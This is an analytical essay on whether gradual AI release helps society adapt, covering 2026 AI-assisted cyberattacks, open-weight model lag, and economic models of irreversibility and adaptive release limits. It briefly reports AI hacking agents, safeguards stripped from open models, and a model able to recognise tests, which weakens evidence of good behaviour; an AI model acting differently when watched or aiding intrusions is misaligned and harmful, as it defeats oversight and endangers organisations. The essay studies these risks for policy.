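Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best case that society will have enough time to adapt. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology", published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes between the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and the slow spread of new habits through society. Methods can improve suddenly, but each of the later stages has its own limits on how fast it can happen.

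The main example is electricity, whose benefits hardly appeared in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people. AI adoption may also be slower than it looks. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Progress is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers couldn't safely gather experience on the road any faster.

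Narayanan and Kapoor's median forecast is that AI will transform the economy over decades, even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, because they think both benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. They recommend resilience as the main policy against catastrophe. If they are right, the size of each step in capability matters much less than it seemed, since even a far better model has no effect in a hospital until the hospital starts using it.

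A hospital's caution slows only its own use of AI. A criminal doesn't have to redesign a factory or satisfy a medical regulator, and can attack a hospital that has never adopted AI. So AI may spread quickly among attackers and slowly among defenders. Some harm also happens before deployment, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, says in *The Gentle Singularity* that people can adapt to almost anything and that living through the changes AI brings will probably feel "impressive but manageable". He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thinks society will become rich enough to consider policies it could never afford before. He still wants developers to solve alignment first, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

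Altman and the pair Narayanan and Kapoor can't both be right about the pace of change. Altman imagines a decade's worth of research being done in a year or even a month, and cites the change in jobs after the industrial revolution as evidence that people will cope. That change took generations, so it is decent evidence that people can adapt at the speed Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but weak evidence that they can adapt at the speed Altman imagines.

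### Cyberattacks in autumn 2026

Cybersecurity is a fairly easy test of the premise that exposure helps society adapt, because defenders had years of warning and already knew most of the remedies. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers combining security-testing software that lets AI agents carry out an attack with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. These agents work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly and cost little. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October.

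The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. This is encouraging, because defenders don't need to invent anything. It is also a poor result for adaptation, because many organisations had left those weaknesses in place for years even though people knew the risk and how to respond. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap".

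Good security practice may not remain sufficient. In December, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned that progress in the best models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The agency's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automatic defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. The current attacks are noisy and easy to detect, but future tools may be stealthier.

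Japan's figures are more dramatic. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives the number of break-ins that businesses reported to the national privacy regulator. The daily rates in the table are calculated from those numbers.

| Period | Reported break-ins | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
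| September 2026 | 303 | 10 |
| October 1 to 16, 2026 | 830 | 52 |

The rate in early October was about five times September's and 15 times the previous year's. Some of the increase may come from companies looking harder once their competitors had been hit, and the regulator's totals don't separate attacks that used AI from others. *Double Trouble* (2026), by Nippon.com staff, attributes many of the attacks to AI tools. The breaches since April exposed about 260 million personal records, roughly twice Japan's population, because many people were in more than one stolen database.

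According to News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks*, the Japanese language once made the country's companies difficult targets for foreign hackers, but AI removed that obstacle. This protection was unplanned, and companies that benefited from it may have had less practice at defending themselves. News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* reports that experts also blamed slow decisions inside organisations for letting damage from cyberattacks spread.

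The attacks led Japan's ruling party to speak of "a state of emergency in cyber space" by October 12, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records*. On October 30 the government promised a package of emergency measures. This was adaptation through exposure, but it came after the damage, and nobody can make stolen personal data secret again. Nearly four years of public experience with ChatGPT and its successors had not persuaded enough organisations to fix ordinary weaknesses beforehand.

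### A buffer of six or seven months

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones roughly measures Toner's buffer, since anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. On October 16, 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the leading open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well in cybersecurity as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

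In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The tests differ, so the two estimates don't show that the lag has started growing again. AISI also tested models on simulated networks with no active defenders, which makes attacks easier than against a well-protected company.

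In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If open models trail closed ones by six or seven months, similar abilities would become freely available in October or November. That timing fits the autumn's attacks but doesn't prove that those abilities caused them. The NCSC thought the attackers' tools offered nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get, so low prices may have mattered more than new skills. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and just over a dollar with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although the cheaper model didn't get as far.

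The buffer is shorter than the lag for some attackers, because anyone who buys illegally resold access to a closed model doesn't need to wait for an open one. Safeguards also add little time after an open release. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, refused none of the hacking tasks.

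Security fixes sometimes help attackers. Firefox's developers publish the code for some fixes before users receive the update. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. This can leave users exposed between the publication of a fix and the arrival of the update, however far open models lag behind closed ones.

Suppose a hospital needs two months to understand a new threat, four to find the money and six to replace its vulnerable software. With a buffer of six and a half months, it remains exposed for five and a half. A reliable forecast five and a half months before the capability first appeared would give it the missing time. But if a new threat appears every six months and the hospital can deal with only one at a time, it will keep falling behind, and after three years it will have dealt with three threats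 out of six.

### Adjustment with limited capacity

In *Too fast to adjust* (2026), the economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati models a similar queue in the job market. He assumes that AI will eventually automate 35% of labour tasks, whatever the speed, and that a tenth of this has already happened. In his model, workers who lose their jobs need retraining, but the system can retrain only about 2.6% of the workforce a year. While they wait, workers can give up and leave the labour force, for example through disability insurance or early retirement.

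A longer queue slows everyone in it. If U is the number of people waiting, Z is the number the system can retrain in a year, and 1.26 is the yearly rate at which a person finishes when there is no queue, then each person's rate is

1.26 × (1 − e^(−x)) / x, where x = 1.26 × U/Z.

With no queue, retraining takes about nine and a half months on average. Retraining takes about 17 months if the queue stays as long as one year's capacity, and about three years if the queue stays as long as three years' capacity.

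Levy Yeyati compares two speeds of adoption. On the slow path, adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level, and job losses peak at exactly what the system can handle. On the fast path, it takes 4.4 years, and job losses peak at 8.75% of the workforce a year, more than three times that capacity. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good is 8% on the slow path and 26% on the fast path. Only the 26% is a prediction, because he used American survey data to set the model to produce the 8%.

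Faster adoption also brings the benefits sooner. For the extra speed to be worth its costs, full adoption would have to raise labour productivity by at least a further 7.2%, counting the value of workers' free time, or 12%, counting market output alone. Two scenarios based on OECD estimates give gains of about 4% and 9%, so the faster path could be a mistake or an improvement. The 7.2% threshold also depends heavily on how much work AI eventually automates. It assumes a share of 35%, and would fall to 3.8% if the share were 25% or rise to 9.9% if it were 45%.

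In the model, companies have an incentive to automate too fast. At the peak of the slow transition, one more displaced worker costs the other people in the queue the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings. Five years later the cost would be only 0.46 years, but the company that automates the job has no reason to wait because it pays none of this cost.

This supports slow adoption, which is not quite the same as gradual release, because a company that releases a better AI system every few months may speed up adoption. The model also suggests that learning along the way has to be rapid to make much difference. If retraining capacity grows by 5% a year, the productivity gain needed to justify the faster path falls only from 7.2% to 6.5%. Exposure would have to make institutions expand much faster than 5% a year before the speed of adoption stopped mattering.

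### When people can't easily go back

Unlike Levy Yeyati, whose workers lose their jobs to AI, Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, considers people who keep their jobs and use AI to do them. In his model, a person who works unaided earns an amount equal to their skill, which ranges from 0 to 1, and a person who uses AI earns a benefit b that doesn't depend on skill. Skill grows towards 1 with practice and fades towards 0 with reliance on AI. People occasionally compare themselves with a colleague and are more likely to copy one who is doing better.

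A community of experts switches to AI only if b is greater than 1, meaning that AI outperforms an expert. Once everyone in the community relies on AI, it returns to relying on experts only if b falls below 0.32 in Lambiotte's main example. If skills never faded, both thresholds would be 1. Between 0.32 and 1, a community can stay in either state, and which one depends partly on its history.

Going back to working without AI is hard because the first person to stop using it has almost no skill left. They do worse than their colleagues and often return to AI before they have recovered their skills. The threshold for going back therefore depends on how fast people relearn. If they relearn twice as fast, it rises from 0.32 to 0.49. How fast skills fade doesn't change this threshold, but it does affect how easily a community becomes dependent on AI.

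A temporary advantage can then have a lasting effect. In a version of the model where people sometimes switch at random, Lambiotte started with communities that worked mostly without AI, temporarily raised the benefit of using AI from 0.6 to 1.2, and then returned it to 0.6. Every simulated community went back to unaided work when the increase lasted 15 units of time, but none did when it lasted 17. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, 17 units are about four months.

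Lambiotte didn't fit the model to data, and he assumed that everyone is alike and can observe everyone else, and that AI helps experts and beginners equally, so the four months are not a forecast. But he cites some evidence that skills fade, from a report that experienced doctors became worse at endoscopy after using AI routinely.

The difficulty for gradual release is that a developer can withdraw an AI model but can't restore the skills people lost while using it. In Lambiotte's model, if AI disappeared, people would go back to working unaided, but badly at first. If AI became only somewhat worse, perhaps because of a flaw that users noticed, they might keep using it. Training people who want to return to unaided work would help, as would keeping some people in practice. In one of Lambiotte's examples, the skill of people who still work without AI counts about three times as much towards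 a return as the skill of those who use it.

### Telling adaptation from habituation and dependence

Altman writes that after some initial shock, most people are "pretty used to" AI. That can be a sign of adaptation or of habituation, in which people react less to a danger that is as large as before. It can also be a sign of dependence, in which people do well with AI but worse without it than they used to. People might feel that they are coping in any of these cases.

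*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) describes a related tension between coping, which preserves existing arrangements, and adaptation, which may require changing them. A school that bans AI-written essays but otherwise changes nothing is trying to cope. If its pupils use AI anyway, it may have to adapt by examining them differently.

Bernardi and colleagues' definition helps here because it holds the capability and its use fixed, so the test of adaptation is whether the same amount of misuse now does less harm.

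| What people observe | Why it may mislead | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people worry about AI | The danger may be the same size | Whether the same kind of attack does less damage than before |
| More companies report breaches | Attempts may have risen even faster | The share of attempts that succeed |
| Staff do better work with AI | They may be losing the ability to work without it | How well they do on a day without AI |

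Breach reports in Japan rose about fivefold in a month, but they count only successful break-ins, so they can't show whether companies were getting better at defence. If attempts rose tenfold, the share that succeeded halved, and companies were getting better at defence while the total damage grew. If attempts only doubled, each one was two and a half times as likely to succeed.

Organisations could collect better evidence without waiting for a disaster. For example, a hospital could work for a day without its AI tools, and a company could attack its own network with the software that criminals use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current efforts to build resilience against AI "uneven and largely untested", so confidence that society is adapting is based on little measurement.

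### Whether release shortens the time available

Even if exposure helps people adapt, release may leave them less time to do it. A successful product attracts rivals and earns money that pays for more computing power. Altman approvingly describes a "flywheel" in which the economic value of AI pays for ever more infrastructure to run stronger systems.

Suppose a dangerous system would arrive in eight years if developers held their models back, and in five if they released them. Society would then have to prepare more than 1.6 times as fast (8/5) with exposure as without it for release to be the better choice. That is easy if people hardly prepare for things they haven't seen, but much harder if most of the work, such as training doctors or replacing the computers in a power station, takes a fixed amount of time.

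Release may not account for all three lost years. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than was used for GPT-3. Falling costs would have brought in some of these rivals even without release. But a rival that publishes its weights uses up the buffer for everyone, including people who never wanted the first company's product.

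Supporters of release reply that secrecy would be worse, because laboratories would keep improving their models in private and society would face a larger jump later. Even at the old pace of progress, the length of task that AI can handle would grow about 11-fold during two years of secrecy. Someone might also steal a secret model, which would give attackers abilities that most defenders did not yet know existed.

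This is a good argument against secrecy, but a developer can hold a model back without hiding it. It can publish what the model can do, let outside testers examine it and give defenders access first. That would start the buffer without releasing the model to everyone, though announcing an impressive model also attracts investors and rivals. Fewer people would encounter the model, however, and Britain's experience suggests that warnings alone don't get everyone to act. The NCSC had repeatedly told organisations to get the basics right, and many still hadn't when the attacks increased. Early access would help defenders ready to use it, but an organisation that hasn't installed last year's security updates would probably gain little from a model that is better at finding new flaws.

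## Learning by releasing and learning by waiting

People can learn about a technology's dangers by using it more widely, or by waiting while research continues. Wider use may do irreversible harm, and waiting postpones the benefits. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, first for the development of natural land and more recently for AI. Their models show which facts would favour early release, but not how dangerous AI is.

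### The value of keeping a choice open

In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners could postpone the road and still build it later, but they couldn't get the forests back after building it. Henry showed that people who replace an uncertain future value with its average make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974) reached the same conclusion in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*.

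The reasoning also applies to AI. Suppose nobody can withdraw an AI system after its release. It brings a benefit worth 10 in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that it is dangerous, in which case it also does harm worth 40 in each period. On average, a period of use is worth 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2.

If nobody will learn anything in the meantime, releasing the system now is worth 4 and releasing it one period later is worth 2, so releasing now is better. But if researchers will find out by the second period whether the system is dangerous, waiting is worth 8, twice as much as releasing now. Waiting brings nothing in the first period, then an 80% chance of gaining 10 and a 20% chance of avoiding a disaster by never releasing the system.

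The prospect of information raises the value of waiting from 2 to 8. Economists call the difference of 6 the quasi-option value, or option value for short. Waiting is not always best, even though option value is never negative. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, corrected another economist's work that had confused these two claims. If the chance of danger were only 5%, the option value would be 1.5, but releasing now would be worth 16 and waiting only 9.5. In this example, immediate release is best when the chance of danger is below one in seven, or about 14%. Without the prospect of information, it would be best below 25%.

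The original result covers all-or-nothing choices and benefits that rise in proportion to use. Later economists found exceptions in more complicated cases, but *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) argues that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

Two other limits matter more for AI. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delay gains nothing if the uncertainty remains afterwards. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. The OECD's example is climate change, which continues while governments study it. A company that holds back its AI system may face a similar problem if its rivals keep building theirs.

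### When lessons arrive with time

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply this reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, each sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors using it can switch back, but others cannot and suffer the damage. The more powerful the technology has become, the greater the damage.

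Acemoglu and Lensman's most important assumption is that people learn at the same rate however few sectors use the technology. If a disaster is coming, it has the same chance of becoming apparent each year. Each year without signs of disaster is therefore reassuring, even if nobody uses AI that year. They defend this as a reasonable simplification because people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

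A sector should switch once its immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. That loss is the product of four things: the current probability that a disaster is coming, the rate at which it would appear, the chance that the sector gets stuck, and the size of the loss if it does. Sectors with the least to lose should switch first. Adoption should usually start slowly and speed up only when people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

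In their numerical example, the initial probability of disaster is 20%. They doubled the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts to include lesser harms. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to appear, so the probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40. If one occurred, half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it, and the damage would be one to five times their output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

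A technology that improves faster should take longer to spread, partly because the possible damage grows faster too. Most of its benefits also lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up relatively little of them. Under their rule, the faster technology in the example gets its first users after about nine years instead of 18, but takes longer to reach the riskiest sectors. The result also depends on the damage being larger than the benefit. In sectors where it is smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

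The 40 and 60 years are only illustrative. In the example, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so waiting forgoes very little benefit in the early years. The damage is also far smaller than human extinction.

The prior probability of danger determines how much reassurance people need before they switch. In the example, the odds of disaster halve about every 14 quiet years, so someone who starts with twice the odds needs about 14 more quiet years to become equally confident. They might adopt somewhat sooner because the technology will have improved in the meantime. A higher prior delays adoption but never rules it out, since enough quiet years will reassure anyone who isn't already certain of disaster.

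### When lessons come from use

Altman, by contrast, said in an interview quoted in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) that the only way to deal properly with AI's risks is to "ship product and learn". If he is right, people learn nothing from years of waiting in which AI has no users.

In the economist Joshua Gans's model in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), society chooses how widely to use AI in the first of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out equals the share of possible cases in which it is used. Using AI in 30% of cases gives a 30% chance of discovering the harm, and not using it gives no chance.

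Suppose first that people can stop using AI as soon as they learn that it is harmful. The best choice is then to use it everywhere or nowhere. Using it everywhere is worthwhile if

p < (1 + w)b / (d + wb),

where p is the probability that AI is harmful, b is its benefit per period, d is the harm per period, and w is the weight that people give to the second period compared with the first. (The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs in its proof give a plus.)

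With the earlier numbers and equal weight on both periods, the threshold probability of danger is 40%. Release can therefore make sense even when people expect it to do more harm than good at first. At a 30% probability of danger, the first period brings an average loss of 2. But there is a 70% chance that people find the system safe and gain 10 in the second period, so release gains 5 overall on average.

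If people can't stop using AI, they may learn that it is harmful too late to act on it. In that case, someone fairly optimistic should limit the release somewhat and expand it only if no harm appears. Someone moderately pessimistic may still want a partial release, because good results would allow a much larger one later.

The table applies the same numbers to both ways of learning. It shows the highest probability of danger at which release in the first period is still worthwhile. In the first row, research settles the question by the second period. The thresholds in the second row follow from Gans's assumptions.

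| How people learn about the danger | If they can undo the release | If they can't undo it |
|---|---|---|
| By waiting | 25% | 14% |
| By using the system | 40% | 14% for a full release, about 29% for a partial one |

The 25% threshold is the probability at which a period of use stops being worthwhile on average. Learning doesn't change it, because people will get the same information and can act on it whether or not they release the system. If they can learn only through use, releasing the system also lets them learn, so the threshold rises to 40%. If they can't undo the release, the probability should be below 14% before they release the system to everyone, even if they can learn only through use.

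Gans was writing mainly about harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. The model works less well for catastrophe, because people have to survive the first period to use what they learned. Even in the most favourable case, making the harm 100 times larger lowers the threshold from 40% to about 0.5%. And people could not undo a failure that ended human control.

The prior probability has a different role here than in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. If it is above the threshold, nobody uses AI, so nobody learns anything that could change their mind. A society that starts out too pessimistic can therefore stay that way forever, even if AI is safe. This is probably the strongest argument for learning by releasing, but it holds only if there is no other way to learn.

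### How much use is enough

Long before either model, Fisher and Hanemann identified two questions that theory can't answer. Can people get the information only by going ahead with the project? If so, how much of it do they need to carry out?

Fisher and Hanemann's examples show that developing a resource is sometimes necessary to learn about it. An oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil off the California coast. But people who want to know whether a forest contains medicinal plants can send biologists, and clearing the forest would teach them nothing about the plants. Fisher and Hanemann thought that most uncertainty about environmental harm was like the forest example.

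Gans notes that laboratory testing works best when real use resembles the test, as with many medicines and building materials. It works less well when AI changes how people behave. A test might show that a chatbot can write a student's essay, but not how students and schools will adjust over several years.

The answer to the second question can matter just as much. In the earlier example, suppose that an irreversible release to 1% of users would reveal whether the system was dangerous. That release would be worth 7.96, compared with 4 for a release to everyone and 8 for waiting when research revealed the same thing without any loss. So even if Altman is right that people can learn only through use, that does not necessarily justify releasing a system to everyone.

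Guerreiro and colleagues model such limited releases. If n people take part in a test, and k are needed to be certain of learning something, the chance of learning something is (n/k)^a, where a is between 0 and 1. A test with 1% of the necessary users has a 10% chance of learning something if a is 0.5, but a 63% chance if a is 0.1. Nobody has measured a for AI, and it probably differs from one danger to another.

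They recommend that a regulator first decide whether to allow full release or require a limited test, then use any test results to decide whether to allow wider release or withdraw the system. A tax on expected harm would work less well, because the regulator can't observe how dangerous a developer thinks its system is. They cite Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real example of such a test.

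More time can sometimes make up for fewer users. If a flaw appears once in every 100,000 conversations, about 460,000 conversations give a 99% chance of seeing it. A product with a million conversations a day reaches that number in half a day, while a trial with 10,000 people who each have one conversation a day takes 46 days. The trial exposes far fewer people, but it wouldn't include every kind of user or show what happens when a whole society uses the system.

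### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both ways of learning. They place a technology on a grid, with its scale on one side and time on the other. Scale can mean how far a company has developed the technology or how widely people use it. This invented example shows what people might know about an AI system at four points on the grid:

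| | After one month | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 users | Common faults | Slow effects on individual users |
| 100 million users | Rare faults and unusual misuse | Slow effects on schools, workplaces and politics |

Developers can learn more about an AI system by releasing it to more users or by observing its use for longer. But there is no general way to say whether 100 million users over a month would reveal more than 10,000 users over two years. Even the results of both might not show what would happen with 100 million users over two years, since some effects need both scale and time.

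In gradual release, a developer moves through this grid by increasing the scale, waiting, and increasing it again. Koh and Sanguanmoo also allow later information to change the meaning of earlier results. For example, months of good behaviour by a model become less reassuring if researchers discover that it can recognise tests.

In this model, the technology is either good or bad for society, and greater scale increases the gain or the harm. A developer can increase the scale but never reduce it. It knows at least as much as the regulator, and its interests differ from society's because it cares relatively more about gains or less about harms. Suppose a larger release has a 40% chance of benefiting society by 10 and a 60% chance of harming it by 10. The expected result for society is a loss of 2. A developer that receives all of the gain but bears only half of the harm expects to gain 1,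 so it goes ahead.

The regulator doesn't know what the developer has learned privately or exactly how far their interests differ. It could impose taxes, subsidies, a permanent cap or some combination of these. Koh and Sanguanmoo ask which policy gives society the best result in the worst case. They construct their answer, an adaptive speed limit, as follows:

1. The regulator imagines that it controls the technology itself and has only the information available to it.
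2. It works out how far it would scale the technology at each date, depending on what it had learned by then.
3. It makes that plan the developer's upper limit. The developer pays nothing for staying at or below the limit and is forbidden to exceed it.

A regulator might, for example, allow 10,000 users in the first three months, then raise the limit to a million if no serious harm had appeared. Otherwise, the limit would stay at 10,000. The limit never falls, because in the model nobody can reduce the scale.

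The first theorem is that no policy offers a better guarantee than the speed limit, whatever the developer learns and however much it favours scaling up. If the developer has no private information, the regulator can't do better than controlling the technology itself, so no policy can guarantee more than that. The harder part of the proof is showing that the speed limit always does at least as well. If the developer goes up to the limit, it follows the regulator's own plan. If it stops earlier, it must have a reason, such as private bad news or the hope of learning more before an irreversible step. Because the developer is more eager to scale up than society is, a reason good enough to slow the developer is also good enough for society.

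The second theorem concerns whether the regulator would keep to its policy later. Some other policies offer the same guarantee, such as keeping the same limit but paying the developer to reach it. After a while, however, the regulator would want to stop paying, because the payments could tempt a developer with private bad news to keep going. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the number of possible scales is finite, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both offers the best guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it. This matters in politics because companies are more likely to plan around a limit they expect to last.

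### What the theorems leave open

Neither theorem determines how high the limit should be. That depends on the regulator's plan in the first step, which depends on how likely society thinks danger is, how large the gains and harms could be, and how quickly people will learn. The policy is robust to the regulator's ignorance about the developer, but not to the regulator's mistakes about these questions. A regulator with a low prior probability of danger might set a limit so high that it never slowed anyone down, while one with a high prior might allow no use until research suggested the risk was lower. The theorems would apply equally to both policies, since both are adaptive speed limits.

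The results also depend on the developer being too eager. If a company were more cautious than society, perhaps because it feared lawsuits, it might stop below the limit when going further would be better for everyone. The model has only one developer, so it doesn't cover a race between companies or countries. It also has only one measure of scale, so it can't distinguish releasing a weak system to millions of people from keeping a powerful one for the company's own staff.

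Koh and Sanguanmoo leave it to democratic debate to decide where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They don't claim that AI already needs a limit. In June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, they wrote that the 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal.

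They also describe an extension in which waiting gives people time to make a dangerous technology safe, through research, new laws or better defences. This may be harder once the technology is widely used. Their theorems still hold, but the regulator now has to estimate how quickly people will fix the dangers as well as discover them. The extension favours a lower limit at first if society uses the time well, but the extra time is worth much less if organisations leave known weaknesses in place for years, as many did before the cyberattacks of autumn 2026.

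## What a catastrophe estimate adds

Economists who model early release weigh a technology's benefits against its harm, so the probability of harm always affects their answer. People who mainly want to avoid a catastrophe ask only whether one is less likely if developers release AI systems gradually or if they hold them back. A high probability of catastrophe may help little in choosing between these policies, because it makes both more dangerous.

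### A small model of the choice

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose a developer has a new AI system that may contain a serious flaw.

- p is the chance that the system has a flaw that will end in catastrophe if nobody corrects it.
- dR is the chance that gradual release reveals the flaw.
- dH is the chance that laboratory study reveals it while the developer holds the system back.
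- f is the chance that people fix the flaw once they know about it.
- r is the chance that an early failure after release is already irrecoverable.

Under gradual release, people avoid the catastrophe if use reveals the flaw, the failure that reveals it is recoverable, and somebody then fixes it. The chance of all this is f(1 − r)dR. If the developer holds the system back, people only have to find the flaw and fix it, and the chance of that is f·dH. The risk of catastrophe is therefore

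- p[1 − f(1 − r)dR] under gradual release
- p[1 − f·dH] under holding back.

Since p and f appear in the same way in both formulas, release is safer exactly when (1 − r)dR is greater than dH, whatever p is.

The premises behind gradual release affect the other quantities. If AI advances in small steps and people learn from failures, dR is high. If failures are recoverable, r is low. When the rest of society adapts, f rises, because it covers fixes by anyone.

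OpenAI argued for its policy in much the same way, without giving a probability of catastrophe. It described the release of ChatGPT as a Rorschach test, because how people in the field judged it depended on the kind of progress they expected.

### Which policy is safer

Someone who accepts the premises might think that release has a 70% chance of revealing the flaw and laboratory study has a 40% chance. They might also think that people fix 80% of the flaws they discover and that only 5% of early failures are irrecoverable. On these estimates, release prevents 53% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen (0.8 × 0.95 × 0.7), and holding back prevents 32% (0.8 × 0.4).

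Someone who rejects the premises might think that release has only a 30% chance of revealing the flaw, because failures in today's systems tell us little about later ones, and that 30% of early failures are irrecoverable. Release then prevents 17% of the catastrophes (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3), while holding back still prevents 32%.

| p | Risk under release if the premises hold | Risk under holding back | Risk under release if the premises fail |
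|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.47% | 0.68% | 0.83% |
| 10% | 4.7% | 6.8% | 8.3% |
| 30% | 14.0% | 20.4% | 25.0% |

In every row, release is safer than holding back if the premises hold and more dangerous if they fail. Someone who only wants the lower risk can therefore choose a policy without knowing p.

For someone who accepts the premises, the result is fairly robust. Even if developers who held a system back fixed every flaw they found, they would face a risk of 0.6p, compared with 0.468p under release. Release could also make a dangerous flaw more likely, for example by speeding up a race between companies, but it would still have the lower risk unless it raised p by more than about 45%.

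Better study before release could close the gap, though. If it revealed more than 66.5% of flaws, holding back would be safer. This is plausible, because OpenAI used its long-running model internally, without releasing it publicly, and found failures that its tests had missed.

In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist and journalist Tim Harford doubts that trading estimates is a good way to start serious conversations about AI. He retells a story about a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast might have been accurate, but the company hadn't considered whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. An accurate catastrophe estimate would be similarly unhelpful to someone who didn't know whether early failures were recoverable.

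People may not need a single number. A brief by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends other ways of handling uncertainty about AI risk. In its example, someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, so the chance of rolling a star could be anything from one in six to four in six. Similarly, someone might only be able to place p between 1% and 30%, but they would get the same answer from the table anywhere in that range.

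The choice matters more when the estimate is higher. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calculates that reducing the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. By the same arithmetic, choosing release when the premises hold saves about 17 million lives if p is 1% and more than 500 million if p is 30%. Release is the better choice in both cases, but a mistake would lead to far more deaths on average if p is 30%.

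### When delay has a cost

So far the model has left out the benefits of having AI sooner. These are another reason for release if the premises hold. If the premises fail, people have to weigh the benefits against the 0.152p that release adds to the risk.

Suppose that avoiding the delay is worth 1% of what a catastrophe would destroy. Release is then better if the added risk, 0.152p, is below 1%, or p is below about 6.6%. If p is 5%, the added risk is 0.76 percentage points, so release is better. If p is 10%, the added risk is 1.52 points, and holding back is better. The estimate can therefore determine which of these two policies to choose for people who reject the premises, though it makes no difference to that choice for people who accept them.

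Harford reports current estimates on both sides of the threshold. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. AI forecasters in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook project give less than a 5% chance that AI will kill roughly a billion people by 2050. These estimates cover different events over different periods, and none is exactly p.

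The 1% matters as much as the estimate does:

| What avoiding the delay is worth, compared with what a catastrophe would destroy | Release is better if p is below |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 6.6% |
| 5% | 33% |
| More than 15.2% | any value |

About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If advanced AI would have prevented all of those deaths, and only people alive today count, a 16-month delay would mean that about 1% of the population dies who would otherwise have lived. For most releases, this assumption overstates the harm of delay, since holding back one model for a few months doesn't keep a cure for ageing from anybody.

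Waiting also leaves people exposed to other dangers for longer. The forum post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* compares this added risk with the benefit of having more time to find and fix problems with AI. By Harford's figures, the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 is 8.5%, and AI accounts for between zero and nearly 5 percentage points of that. Other causes therefore contribute roughly 0.15% to 0.35% a year, and AI might prevent only some of those disasters.

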